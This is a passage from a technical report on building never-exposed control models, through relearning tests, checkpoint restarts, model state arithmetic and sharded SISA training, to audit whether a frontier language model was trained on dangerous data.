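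A pair of twins can also be too small for any threshold to tell them apart. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe for an association given in the prompt stayed near chance in models of 160 and 410 million parameters, but reached an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.71 in models of 1 billion or more. With such a probe, twins of 410 million parameters would look alike whatever data they had trained on.

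### Question sets

A large model can easily score above a threshold set on small models, even if it never saw the data in question. In the marine toxins example, an evaluator might set the threshold at 33 percent, between the small twins' scores. The frontier model trained without the papers scored 71 percent, so the test would wrongly classify it as exposed.

*Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026) shows scores rising with model size when the questioning procedure stays fixed. The procedure recovered 27.3 percent of a pooled body of knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter model, 36.9 percent from a 70-billion-parameter model and 39.0 percent from a 405-billion-parameter model. Without never-exposed controls, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from better inference.

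If the developer has tried to remove the knowledge, the error can be in the opposite direction. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), larger models trained with gradient ascent (which raises the loss on the target text) lost more of their ability to answer the target questions but kept more of the corresponding biographical information. A question set would then miss more of the surviving knowledge in a large model than in a small one.

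### Relearning speed

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until each matched the loss of the unfiltered model of the same size. For every kind of model, the amount of text needed relative to pretraining compute fell as the models got larger, and it fell fastest for those treated with RMU. RMU is an unlearning method that pushes a trained model's internal activity on the target subject toward a random pattern. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the one trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many.

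For inference C, the RMU model resembles a frontier model whose developer has hidden the knowledge, and the filtered models resemble never-exposed controls. The gap between them widened with model size, which is encouraging for the test. But developers usually filter whole documents, and the margin against that control was only 1.5, which variation between seeds might erase.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran similar tests on models they trained themselves. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed to reach the loss of its unfiltered twin.

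| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering plus suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The document-filtered models needed almost the same number of tokens at every size, but pretraining grew about ninefold over this range, so the tokens needed fell about twelvefold as a share of pretraining. A threshold set in tokens would therefore have held up fairly well, while one set as a percentage of pretraining would have failed. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used a fixed number of tokens, fine-tuning models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters on the same 512 sequences, about half a million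 tokens.

The last column shows that a model can relearn slowly even if it has seen the data. Every 50 steps of pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi trained these models to predict some of the removed medical documents worse, using a gentler setting for the largest model than for the smaller ones. The largest model had therefore processed target documents, yet it needed 20 times as many tokens to relearn as the model that was only filtered. A test of relearning speed would wrongly classify it as never exposed to the data, though its abilities may match those of a model that never was.

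In protein models, the compute needed for relearning rose with model size. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) withheld viral proteins from models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Matching the unfiltered twin on one group of viral proteins took 0.29 to 0.44 × 10^18 FLOP at 150 million parameters and 14 to 24 × 10^18 at 3 billion. Larger models improved more with each fine-tuning step, but they had a larger gap to close because their unfiltered twins were so much better at viral proteins. Part of the disagreement with Rathi and Radford comes from the unit of measurement, because Maiwald and colleagues trained all sizes on the same number of tokens. But their larger models also needed more fine-tuning tokens in absolute terms.

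A relearning test on a frontier model has to use a fixed score as its target, because there is no twin whose performance could set one. A model that is better at everything else may reach that score sooner, even if it was never exposed to the data.

### Why a never-exposed model can learn quickly

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured this effect. They trained chess models on recorded games but excluded replies to check from the training loss. When they added these replies back to the loss, the most advanced models reached a set level of skill with less than 1 percent of the tokens that a new model of the same size needed from scratch, or 3.1 to 7.5 percent counting the steps that restored the optimizer state. The models had already read the replies as context, so they were not completely unexposed, but the result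 still shows that fast learning alone is poor evidence of exposure.

Models that had once learned the skill and then lost it were even faster. Starting from the same score, the models that had never trained on the replies needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens, so the test worked for chess. For subject–verb agreement in 300-million-parameter language models, the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7, so a threshold would often fail there.

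The amount of training a model needed to reach the required level on the withheld skill depended mainly on how far its general training had advanced. Marosi and Antal compared each model with a second one that had trained on the skill and had the same size and the same loss on everything else. For every logit (a unit of log-odds) by which the second model exceeded the required level, the training needed fell about tenfold in chess and web text. This measure ranked 85 percent of pairs of runs correctly by the training they needed, while the model's own score on the withheld skill ranked 53 percent correctly, barely better than chance.

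They also withheld the training signal for the capitals of countries from models of 7 billion parameters. Learning the capitals then took 0.28 to 1.45 times as much training as a line fitted to models of up to 431 million parameters predicted. This is encouraging for extrapolating to models 16 times larger, but the reference model is about 170 times larger than the 7-billion-parameter models.

### How a threshold goes wrong, and how several sizes help

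An invented example shows how a threshold can fail in either direction. An evaluator suppresses the exposed twin's knowledge of a subject in a pair of 1-billion-parameter models. That twin then relearns the subject in 40 steps, while the never-exposed twin takes 360 steps to learn it. The evaluator sets the threshold at 120 steps and applies it to a 1-trillion-parameter model.

Suppose the number of steps halves with each tenfold increase in size. At 1 trillion parameters, an exposed model would need 5 steps and a never-exposed one would need 45. Both are under the threshold of 120, so the evaluator would wrongly accuse the developer of the never-exposed model. If the number of steps doubles instead, the two models would need 320 and 2,880 steps. Both are over the threshold, so the exposed model would pass.

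With pairs at several sizes, the evaluator can see which way the numbers move. In the halving case, the results would look like this:

| Parameters | Exposed | Never-exposed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 80 | 720 | 240 |
| 1 billion | 40 | 360 | 120 |
| 10 billion | 20 | 180 | 60 |
| 1 trillion (extrapolated) | 5 | 45 | 15 |

The evaluator should also allow for error in the trend. If the true factor for each tenfold increase could be from 0.4 to 0.6, an exposed frontier model would need 3 to 7 steps and a never-exposed one would need 29 to 65. A result between 7 and 29 would be inconclusive.

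The two columns need separate fits because their step counts may fall at different rates. If the never-exposed models had needed 720, 240 and 80 steps, the forecast for 1 trillion parameters would be 9 steps for a never-exposed model and 5 for an exposed one, too close for a usable test. As with the compute slowdown, the evaluator can check the method by predicting the step counts of the largest pair before training it.

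Such small counts also make the test coarse. At Rathi and Radford's batch size of 40,960 tokens, the 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's table would be between two and three steps. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a finer measure, the amount of generalizable information a model absorbs during fine-tuning. A model absorbs less when learning to use what it already knows than when learning something new. This measure would still drift with model size, because a capable model that was never exposed to the data may also have little left to learn.

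### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

A threshold should drift less if the fine-tuning text contains nothing about the target. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues used various unlearning methods to make small image classifiers forget unusual images of airplanes, then fine-tuned the classifiers on only the other images. For many methods, accuracy on the forgotten images rose from about 50 percent to nearly 100, while a model retrained without those images stayed at 50.

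Marosi and Antal saw the same contrast in chess. They tested models on replying to check, after further training on data that contained no such replies. Within 12 steps, models that had unlearned the skill by gradient ascent recovered most of it, while models that had never trained on it barely changed. O'Brien and colleagues' test with encyclopedia text fits this pattern. A model never exposed to the data in question should show no change, whatever its size, so the evaluator has less to extrapolate from small models to large ones.

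The text has to be truly unrelated, though. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered 3-billion-parameter model to predict the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins also improved, which closed 63 percent of the model's original gap to the unfiltered model. An evaluator could easily mistake such an improvement for hidden knowledge coming back.

### Calibrating inside the large model

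Direct evidence at frontier scale is missing. The largest models in these studies with even an approximate twin trained without the data in question have about 7 billion parameters. Researchers have probed or questioned larger models, but none of those has such a twin.

A developer could avoid extrapolating across model sizes by inventing a few hundred facts, planting a random half in the frontier model's own training text and withholding the rest. Running the relearning test on both halves would give X(L) and U(L) for those facts, but the developer would have to plan the experiment before training.

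The planted facts would have to resemble the real ones closely. When Marosi and Antal shuffled capitals among countries, their 7-billion-parameter model needed 12 times as many tokens to learn the false pairs as the true ones, even though the false pairs were only 1.3 times as hard to learn from scratch. A threshold based on arbitrary facts would therefore be too high for real knowledge, and a model that had never seen the documents but learned real chemistry quickly would look as if it had seen them.

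## Restarting from a checkpoint saved before exposure

A developer that has kept its old checkpoints can build a full-size control without training from scratch. If the target data entered training late, any checkpoint saved before that point is a partly trained model that has never seen the data. The developer can finish training it without the target data and compare the result with the original model. Both models are the same size and share most of their training, so the comparison doesn't require extrapolating from small models.

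The developer first searches the training log for the earliest batch that contained a target document, then loads the last checkpoint saved before that batch, together with its optimizer state. Training continues on the same batches in the same order, but without the target documents. Finally, the developer repeats the original model's post-training. *Rewriting History* describes restarting from a checkpoint and training without a set of documents as a general method for testing how those documents affect a model. However, it compares the two versions at the next saved checkpoint. A control has to run to the end of training, because later text can strengthen or erase the effect.

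The search for the first exposure is the step most likely to go wrong, because a checkpoint is never-exposed only if all the text before it was clean. If the restart begins 90 percent of the way through a run on 70 trillion tokens, the first 63 trillion must contain no target data, even in paraphrase. *Rewriting History* notes that only the simplest searches, such as looking for particular terms, are practical on whole pretraining sets. Later stages can also leak information about the target data, so the developer has to replace any post-training examples written by a model that had seen that data.

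### The records a restart needs

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints with optimizer state | Starting point for the new run |
| Training text and an ordered list of the documents in each batch | Finding the first exposure and repeating the order |
| Random seeds, learning rates and batch boundaries | Repeating each step under the same conditions |
| Training code, software versions and type of chip | Keeping the arithmetic as similar as possible |
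| Post-training data, grading models and settings | Repeating the later stages |

The step-by-step log takes little space. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) stored the seed, learning rate, step number and batch boundary in 32 bytes for each small batch, with the document identifiers in a separate list. For a continued training run of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the whole log was 0.04 percent of the size of one checkpoint. The checkpoints are large. If a developer stores each weight and its two running averages at four bytes apiece, one checkpoint of a model with 1.2 trillion parameters takes about 14 terabytes, and a hundred take 1.4 petabytes.

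A developer generally cannot reconstruct these records after an ordinary run, so it has to decide before training to keep them. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, also urge developers to index when a model encounters each piece of information, which would make the first exposure much easier to find.

### How much of the run has to be repeated

Let C be the compute for pretraining, P the compute for post-training, f the share of pretraining completed before the first exposure, and g the gap between the checkpoint and that exposure, also as a share of pretraining. Then

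cost of restart = (1 − f + g) × C + P

With a checkpoint after every 1 percent of the run, g averages half a percent, small enough to ignore here. If the target data appeared only in the last 10 percent of the reference run, the developer would have to redo 5 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining. At the Indiana site described earlier, this would take about two days instead of three weeks.

Restarting from a checkpoint saves little compute when many target documents are scattered through the run. If k documents each appear once, at random points, they divide the run into k + 1 stretches with the same expected length. The first document therefore appears, on average, after 1/(k + 1) of the run, and the developer has to repeat the remaining k/(k + 1).

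| Target data in the reference run | Expected share before first exposure | Pretraining to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | 100% | None |
| Last 10 percent only | 90% | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 document at a random point | 50% | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10 documents at random points | 9% | 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 100 documents at random points | 1% | 4.95 × 10^26 FLOP |

In the last case, a restart will hardly ever save even 10 percent of the run, because the chance that all 100 documents fall in the final 90 percent is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If the developer trains on some documents more than once, k has to count every appearance. In Abdullah X's test with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, removing a random 5 percent of the examples meant restarting from the beginning, because the first of them came up at step 2 of 1,266. The restart took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the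 original run.

Restarts therefore suit knowledge that arrives in one late block, such as a licensed collection of laboratory manuals added in the annealing stage, or a set of fine-tuning examples. They don't suit topics that people discuss all over the web, because the first relevant page turns up almost as soon as training begins. Many dangerous subjects appear both in late blocks and across the web. In the project by O'Brien and colleagues, restarting before the short annealing stage would have taken little compute, but the model would still have been trained on any target data in the main stage. The restart would have measured what the annealing data added to existing knowledge, but it would not have shown what a never-exposed model would do.

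Some *unlearning* methods mask such leftovers with noise. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) goes back a fixed number of steps, trains on the remaining data, and adds random noise to the weights to hide what is left of the deleted data's influence. This can give the looser kind of formal guarantee, with a margin set by ε and δ. However, the method computes each step from the entire dataset, which is impossible for a language model trained on trillions of tokens. The noise also adds another difference between the control and the original.

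### Repeating a run exactly

Even a restart that removes no data will usually end with different weights. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes post-training runs that shared a base model, a seed and other settings but did not match bit for bit. The seed fixed the data order but not the order in which the chips added numbers.

That order matters because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. Chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the grouping can vary. The small differences then accumulate over many steps.

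The simplest remedy is a sham restart, which begins from the same checkpoint as the real restart but keeps the target data that the real one leaves out. If the original model scores 41 percent on the toxin questions, the sham restart 40 and the real restart 27, removing the target data probably caused the drop. If the sham restart scores 33, much of the drop may come from chance or from a mistake in repeating the run. This check doubles the compute, but without it the developer can't distinguish the effect of removing the data from the effect of restarting.

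A developer can also try to eliminate the randomness. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites guidance that carefully set seeds and the right software settings can make training repeatable on one platform, but generally not across different chip designs or software versions. A developer that restarts a year later on newer chips would probably be unable to reproduce the original run exactly.

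Abdullah X fixed these settings on a single GPU and continued training three models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In each case, a rerun without the deleted examples matched a separate reference run in every weight and in the optimizer state. The match shows that the procedure is repeatable and does not need the deleted text. It would not reveal a mistake in the code the two runs shared, and the reference run used the same checkpoint and much of the same code. X did not test training across several GPUs.

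X's method replaces each deleted example with a blank that has zero weight. It also sums the losses in a batch, because averaging them would give the remaining examples more weight whenever one was missing. When X instead closed the gaps by moving later examples forward, the final model weights differed. "The model trained without the target data" can thus refer to several slightly different models, and the developer should say which one it built.

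In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) went further and made a training run repeatable on different kinds of hardware. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. They fixed the order of every sum and made the order of the text independent of the number of chips. In ordinary training, the order of the text can change if a restart uses a smaller cluster. They also published a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can repeat a single step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches exactly.

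Such a check would matter to a regulator because a restart is convincing only if the target data was absent before the chosen checkpoint, and an outsider normally has to trust the developer's log on this. With exact replay, auditors can confirm that the declared text produced the published checkpoints, with nothing added secretly. They still have to search the declared text for target data.

With exact matching, training on the largest cluster tested was about five times slower than with ordinary software. If the same ratio held for the reference run, a developer could instead train the model normally and train four never-exposed controls from scratch in the same time. Exact matching also helps little when the target data is large, as Banaei and colleagues found. For most purposes, a careful log and a sham restart should be enough.

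### What happens to data seen early

The timing of exposure affects how much the finished model memorizes, as well as the cost of a restart. Wei and colleagues trained six further Hubble models, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, and inserted the extra passages, biographies and test questions only during one half or one quarter of training. When all the insertions came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them, although some had appeared 256 times. Intermediate checkpoints showed that the model had learned the material and then lost it. When the insertions came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread over the whole run.

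A restart thus takes the least compute where the difference is likely to be largest. If the data appeared only in the first quarter of the run, the developer would have to repeat at least 75 percent of it, and the control and the original might still score the same. Equal scores would be a correct measure of current performance, but they would not rule out a difference in relearning, since Marosi and Antal found that a model can recover a lost skill quickly.

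Restarting from a checkpoint saved after a few early exposures costs less than restarting from before them, but it assumes that the model has forgotten them. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this assumption in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*. They trained a partly trained copy of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on questions from several benchmarks, four times each. Its accuracy on those questions rose by an average of 17 percentage points. They then resumed ordinary pretraining, and 87 percent of the gain had disappeared after 25,000 steps, which was 13 percent of the training that remained.

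Larger models may need longer to forget. Bordt and colleagues found that the forgetting curves of their 1-billion and 7-billion models lined up when they stretched the smaller model's curve by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the two sizes. After further training on about five times the compute-optimal number of tokens, their 124-million-parameter model had completely forgotten questions it had seen up to 144 times. If forgetting time keeps growing in proportion to size, a reference model with 1.2 trillion parameters and 70 trillion training tokens may never forget as completely, because its entire run uses only about three times the compute-optimal number of tokens.

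A second method in the same work, based on weight decay, suggests more forgetting. Many training algorithms use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If η is the learning rate and λ the decay setting, each later step multiplies a change made early in training by 1 − ηλ. With η at 3 × 10^−4 and λ at 0.1, about 5 percent of the change remains after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues conclude from calculations of this kind that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the data from the start of its training. But the original change may also have altered what the model learned from later text, and those effects can last after the change itself has decayed.

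Earlier work on the Pythia models, which Biderman and colleagues cite, found that a sequence's position in training made no difference to whether the model memorized it. The conflict with Hubble may arise because natural sequences often have near-copies elsewhere in the training data, while Wei and colleagues confined their insertions to one period. Bordt and colleagues likewise found that models tended to overfit most strongly to examples repeated throughout training, even more than to those seen at the end. The assumption that early exposures fade is therefore safer for a rare document that never reappears than for a subject found all over the web.

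The OLMo-7B experiment also suggests another use for restarts. A developer that filtered its frontier run can make the exposed twin it lacks by loading a late checkpoint, adding the target data and finishing the run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) calls studies that intervene at intermediate checkpoints "continual pretraining experiments". If the subject is dangerous, the developer may not want such a model to exist. It could instead add harmless invented facts and check whether its tests detect them in a full-size model.

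### Using the old checkpoint as it is

Using the old checkpoint itself as the control would take even less compute, since it needs no new training, but the checkpoint lacks everything else the model learned later as well as the target data. If the checkpoint scores 26 percent on the toxin questions and the finished model scores 41 percent, the finished model may have learned the answers from the target data, or it may have become better at chemistry and at exams in general.

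A checkpoint can even fail on text that it has already seen. Biderman and colleagues compared checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model with the finished model. They used only the first 23 million of its 146 million training sequences, which all of the checkpoints had processed.

| Share of training completed | Share of the finished model's memorized sequences that the checkpoint had memorized |
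|---|---|
| 16% | 50% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 45% | 64% |
| 58% | 71% |
| 72% | 81% |
| 86% | 92% |

The checkpoint 16 percent of the way through training failed to reproduce half of the sequences that the finished model could, although it had already trained on all of them. Some of the missed sequences may have appeared again later in training, and the finished model may have completed others because its general ability had improved. Either way, an evaluator who took the checkpoint's failures as evidence that it had not trained on the text would be wrong about half of these sequences.

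Comparison questions can remove part of this confusion. Suppose the developer also has questions about a similar family of toxins, and the training data included no papers on that family. If scores on these questions rise from 27 to 36 percent between the checkpoint and the finished model, general improvement accounts for about 9 of the 15 points gained on the target questions, leaving 6 for the target data. This subtraction, like the one Lesci and colleagues used to measure memorization, assumes that both scores would have risen equally without the target data.

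An unfinished checkpoint is more informative when it succeeds than when it fails. If it already answers most of the target questions correctly, the model did not need the target data to learn the subject, and leaving that data out of the rest of training is unlikely to make the finished model ignorant of it. This test takes very little compute, so a developer should run it before restarting training.

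### Subtracting an estimate of the data's effect

Rezaei and colleagues use the old checkpoint in a different way. Their method, model state arithmetic, estimates how the target data changes a model's weights and subtracts that change from the finished model. They fine-tune a checkpoint with weights θ₀ on the target data, which gives new weights θ₁. The difference between the two is the "forget vector", and the corrected model is

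θ_new = θ_final − α(θ₁ − θ₀)

where α sets how much to subtract. They can also fine-tune the checkpoint on a similar amount of text that the model should keep, and add a multiple of the resulting change. The compute depends on the amount of target data, not on the length of the run. For 300 million tokens and a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, one pass takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 20,000 times less than redoing the last tenth of the reference run.

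The method works best with a checkpoint from before the first exposure. In one test, Rezaei and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about invented authors and then on ordinary web text. They compared the corrected models with one that had never trained on the authors to be forgotten, using a statistical test in which a very low p-value indicates a clear difference. The p-values were 0.42 and 0.70 with checkpoints from before the exposure, and about 10^−9 with a checkpoint from after it. The researchers suspect that a model that has already learned the data gives a poor estimate of how learning it changes the weights.

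A checkpoint from well before the exposure can also work. They also trained OLMo-2-7B on false statements about well-known people and things, which lowered its accuracy on questions about them from 49.8 to 37.6 percent. Subtraction raised accuracy to 47.8 percent with the checkpoint from immediately before the false statements, and to 45.7 percent with one from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier.

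These results are good for an unlearning method, but a control has to meet a higher standard. In another test on OLMo-2-7B, Rezaei and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether the corrected model's answers about the forgotten authors most resembled a retrained model's answers, the true answers or various false ones. The best version matched the retrained model on only 45 percent of the questions. That beat all six other unlearning methods, including RMU at 8 percent, but more than half of the answers still differed from a never-exposed model's.

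The method can also remove too much. After training on a set of books, the model scored 1.00 on a test of whether it had seen the ones it was supposed to forget, which means the test detected them completely. The model retrained without those books scored 0.45. Subtraction with the nearest checkpoint gave 0.37, but with the checkpoint at 2.2 trillion tokens it gave 0.04, so the corrected model showed much less familiarity with the books than a model that had never seen them. An evaluator who used it as a control could then find a difference between it and a frontier model even if the frontier model had never trained on the books. Model state arithmetic can't replace a full restart, but it may be useful for deciding whether one is worth the money.

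### Does the order of training rule out a match?

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) argues that a large class of low-compute methods cannot, in general, match retraining. These methods are "local", meaning that they use only gradients computed on the target data. Gradient ascent is the simplest example. Local methods start from the finished model, without information about the order in which it learned things.

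Their proof concerns linear regression with more parameters than data points. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, and then the same gradient ascent procedure tries to remove the same target data from both. If d₀ is the difference between their weights at the start, the difference after t steps is

d_t = (I + M)^t d₀

where I leaves the difference unchanged and M depends on the target data and the step size. Each step enlarges the part of the difference that affects predictions on the target data. If it grows by 10 percent a step, it is more than 100 times larger after 50 steps. The two models' predictions therefore move apart exponentially, and they cannot both stay close to one retrained model.

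Gradient ascent fails in the long run even if the two models have different targets, to account for the fact that retraining in a different order also gives a different model. The two retrained models stay a fixed distance apart while the two unlearned models keep separating, so eventually at least one unlearned model must miss its target. The proof does not settle whether both could come close if the procedure stopped early, as it does in practice.

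Yu and colleagues tested language models from 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on four datasets, placing the one to be forgotten first, second, third or last, and then applied the same unlearning procedure. The results diverged within a few unlearning steps. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of the unwanted responses by 7.9 when that dataset had come first, but by only 0.2 when it had come last. In a separate test of six training orders, unlearning one wording of a response also suppressed another wording in only two orders.

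The proof by Yu and colleagues doesn't rule out a true restart, because it explicitly excludes methods that use the remaining data, change the original training to prepare for later removal, or have greater access to the model and its data. A restart trains on the remaining data in the recorded order, so it has the information that local methods lack. If the log is correct and the checkpoint is clean, it produces the model that the same procedure would have produced without the target data, apart from randomness in the arithmetic. The proof also doesn't cover model state arithmetic, because that method uses an earlier checkpoint, but it has no comparable guarantee.

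The order of the training data still matters to a developer planning ahead. Saving all the specialist data on a dangerous subject for the last tenth of training would make a restart affordable, but the Hubble results suggest that the released model would then remember more of it. If the same data came first, the model would probably remember less, but training a control would cost almost as much as a second full run.

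## Training in separate shards

A restart saves little when the target data is scattered through the run, because every update after the first target document depends on it. A developer can limit that dependence in advance by splitting the training text into shards and training a separate model on each. A document then affects only the model whose shard contains it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed the best-known version, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). They designed it for companies that have to delete a person's data on request.

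### How SISA works

The developer randomly assigns the training examples to S shards and trains one model on each, without passing weights or gradients between models. The developer also divides each shard into R slices. Each model trains on the first slice of its shard, then on the first two, then on the first three, and so on. The developer saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. In use, every model receives the same question, and a majority vote or an average of their predictions gives the answer.

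To delete an example, the developer looks up its shard and slice, loads the checkpoint saved before that slice, and retrains the shard's model from there without the example. The other models were not trained on the example, so they stay as they are. Bourtoule and colleagues also considered training another model to weight the votes, but it improved accuracy only modestly, and a deletion might have forced them to retrain it too.

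The result meets the definition of exact unlearning, but *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) states the guarantee only for deletion requests that don't depend on the models' earlier outputs. An evaluator who questions the models and then chooses the target data based on their answers breaks this condition. The retrained models still contain nothing from the deleted text, but the answers depend on which documents shared a shard, so the remaining shards may no longer be typical of a fresh random split.

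### The cost of one deletion

Training S shard models, each on 1/S of the text, takes a total compute of C, and retraining one of them from the beginning takes C/S. If each shard model has as many parameters as a single full model would, training that single model would also take C.

Slicing saves part of this. Suppose the model makes the same number of passes at every stage. Stage i covers i slices, so its cost is proportional to i, and the whole shard costs 1 + 2 + … + R = R(R + 1)/2 units. The developer has to repeat stage i if the deleted example was in one of the first i slices, which has a probability of i/R. The expected number of units to repeat is the sum of i × i/R over all stages, or (R + 1)(2R + 1)/6. Dividing by the total gives

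expected cost of one deletion = (C/S) × (2/3 + 1/(3R))

Slicing therefore saves at most a third, however thin the slices. The late stages cost the most, and nearly every deletion affects them.

Developers usually train language models on most of the text only once, so each stage would cover only the new slice. The factor in brackets then becomes (R + 1)/(2R), which approaches one half as the number of slices grows. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) also gives one half for single-pass fine-tuning. With 20 shards and 10 slices, deleting one document from the reference run would take about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 36 times less than retraining everything.

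The original tests used small classifiers with 20 shards of 50 slices each. On shopping records, SISA handled 8 deletions 4.63 times faster than full retraining. On photographs of house numbers, it handled 18 deletions 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both. These speed-ups are close to what the arithmetic predicts. For the shopping records, eight random deletions affect about a third of the 20 shards, and slicing saves nearly a third of the work of retraining those shards, for a predicted speed-up of 4.4.

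The results were much worse on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The speed-up for 39 deletions was only 1.36×, and the share of images with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points. Bourtoule and colleagues found that SISA saves time only when there are fewer than about three deletions per shard.

### Shard models as ready-made controls

Sharded training can provide controls before any data is deleted, because any model whose shard lacks the target data was never exposed to it. Suppose all the papers on marine toxins are in one of 20 shards. The model trained on that shard scores 41 percent on questions about the toxins, and the other 19 models score between 25 and 29 percent. The developer has 19 controls without any extra training and can use the variation in their scores to judge how large a gap chance could produce.

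They are controls for the exposed shard model, however, which is very different from an ordinary frontier model. If the developer split the reference run's 70 trillion tokens into 20 shards, each 1.2-trillion-parameter model would train on 3.5 trillion tokens, or about 3 per parameter instead of 58. Such a model would know less general chemistry, so its failure on the toxin questions would be weak evidence that a model trained on all the other text could not work out the answers.

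The exposed models can also learn too little. If 16 copies of a report land in 16 different shards, each of those models trains on it once, while an ordinary model would train on it 16 times. In the Hubble models of Wei and colleagues, the best test could barely detect a biography inserted once but usually detected one inserted 16 times. An evaluator might therefore find no difference between exposed and unexposed shard models, even though an ordinary model would have learned the report thoroughly.

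Testing all the models together can also hide knowledge that only one of them has. If one model of 20 gives the right answer to a four-choice question a probability of nearly 1 and the rest are guessing, the average probability of that answer is only about 0.29, and random preferences among the other 19 can easily outweigh it. An evaluator should test each model separately, because anyone who had the weights could run the exposed model alone.

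Training all 20 shard models takes as much compute as training one full-size model on all the text. Sharding therefore saves compute only if the developer releases the combined shard models as its product. A developer that releases an ordinary model and also trains a full set of shard models could instead have used the same extra compute to train a full-size control model without the data in question.

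### Scattered documents reach nearly every shard

Knowledge of a dangerous subject usually comes from many documents. If a developer assigns k target documents to S shards at random, a given shard receives none of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^k. The expected number of affected shards is therefore

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

With 20 shards and 100 documents, this is 19.9. The chance that even one shard is clean is about 11 percent.

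Checkpoints within each shard still save a little. If j of the documents fall in one shard, its model has to repeat j/(j + 1) of its training on average, by the same reasoning as for a restart. Averaging over the number of documents a shard may receive gives the share of the whole run to repeat:

1 − S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^(k+1)) / (k + 1)

The table applies both formulas to the reference run with 20 shards, assuming a single pass and frequent checkpoints. The last column gives the share for one ordinary model restarted from a checkpoint.

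| Target documents | Affected shards | Share of run to repeat | Compute to repeat | Share to repeat without shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.5% | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 50% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 22% | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 91% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 80% | 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 99% |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 98% | 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 99.9% |

Sharding therefore works well for removing one person's records but poorly for removing a whole subject. More shards would help, but a developer would need far too many. O'Brien and colleagues defined their biological target with 24,453 papers. If a developer scattered these papers at random, it would need about 3,050 shards before it could expect one with none of the papers. Each shard would hold about 23 billion of the reference run's 70 trillion tokens, fewer than Rathi and Radford used to train a model with 1.8 billion parameters.

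### Sorting the topic into one shard

The developer can avoid this problem by putting all the target documents in the same shard. It then has one model to retrain or drop, and 19 that were trained without those documents.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested a way to sort examples into shards for companies that can predict who is likely to ask for deletion, for instance because attitudes to privacy differ between countries. They ordered the examples by the probability of a deletion request and filled each shard until its expected number of requests reached a limit. In a simulation with three countries, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7 to 94.4 percent.

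In *IDSISA* (2026), Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues grouped examples that people were likely to delete together. With 10 shards, a typical deletion request affected eight or nine shards under random assignment and two to four under this grouping, although another passage in the paper gives four or five for the latter. They chose the groups using a model trained briefly on the whole dataset, so the target data could influence the grouping.

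They also tried to recover accuracy by training each affected model partly to imitate the predictions of unaffected ones. If someone later deletes data from one of the imitated models, that data may already have influenced the models trained to imitate that one. Deeraj S K and colleagues prove that the developer can restore the guarantee by retraining every model that learned from the imitated one, directly or through other models. Anyone building controls would do better to keep the shards isolated.

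Sorting works only if the developer can find nearly all the target documents. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues caught 98 percent of them in a test on labeled documents. At that rate, it would miss about 490 of the 24,453 papers. If these were spread across the other 19 shards, the formula above implies that every shard would almost certainly contain at least one. The 19 models would have seen very little target data, but none would be strictly never-exposed.

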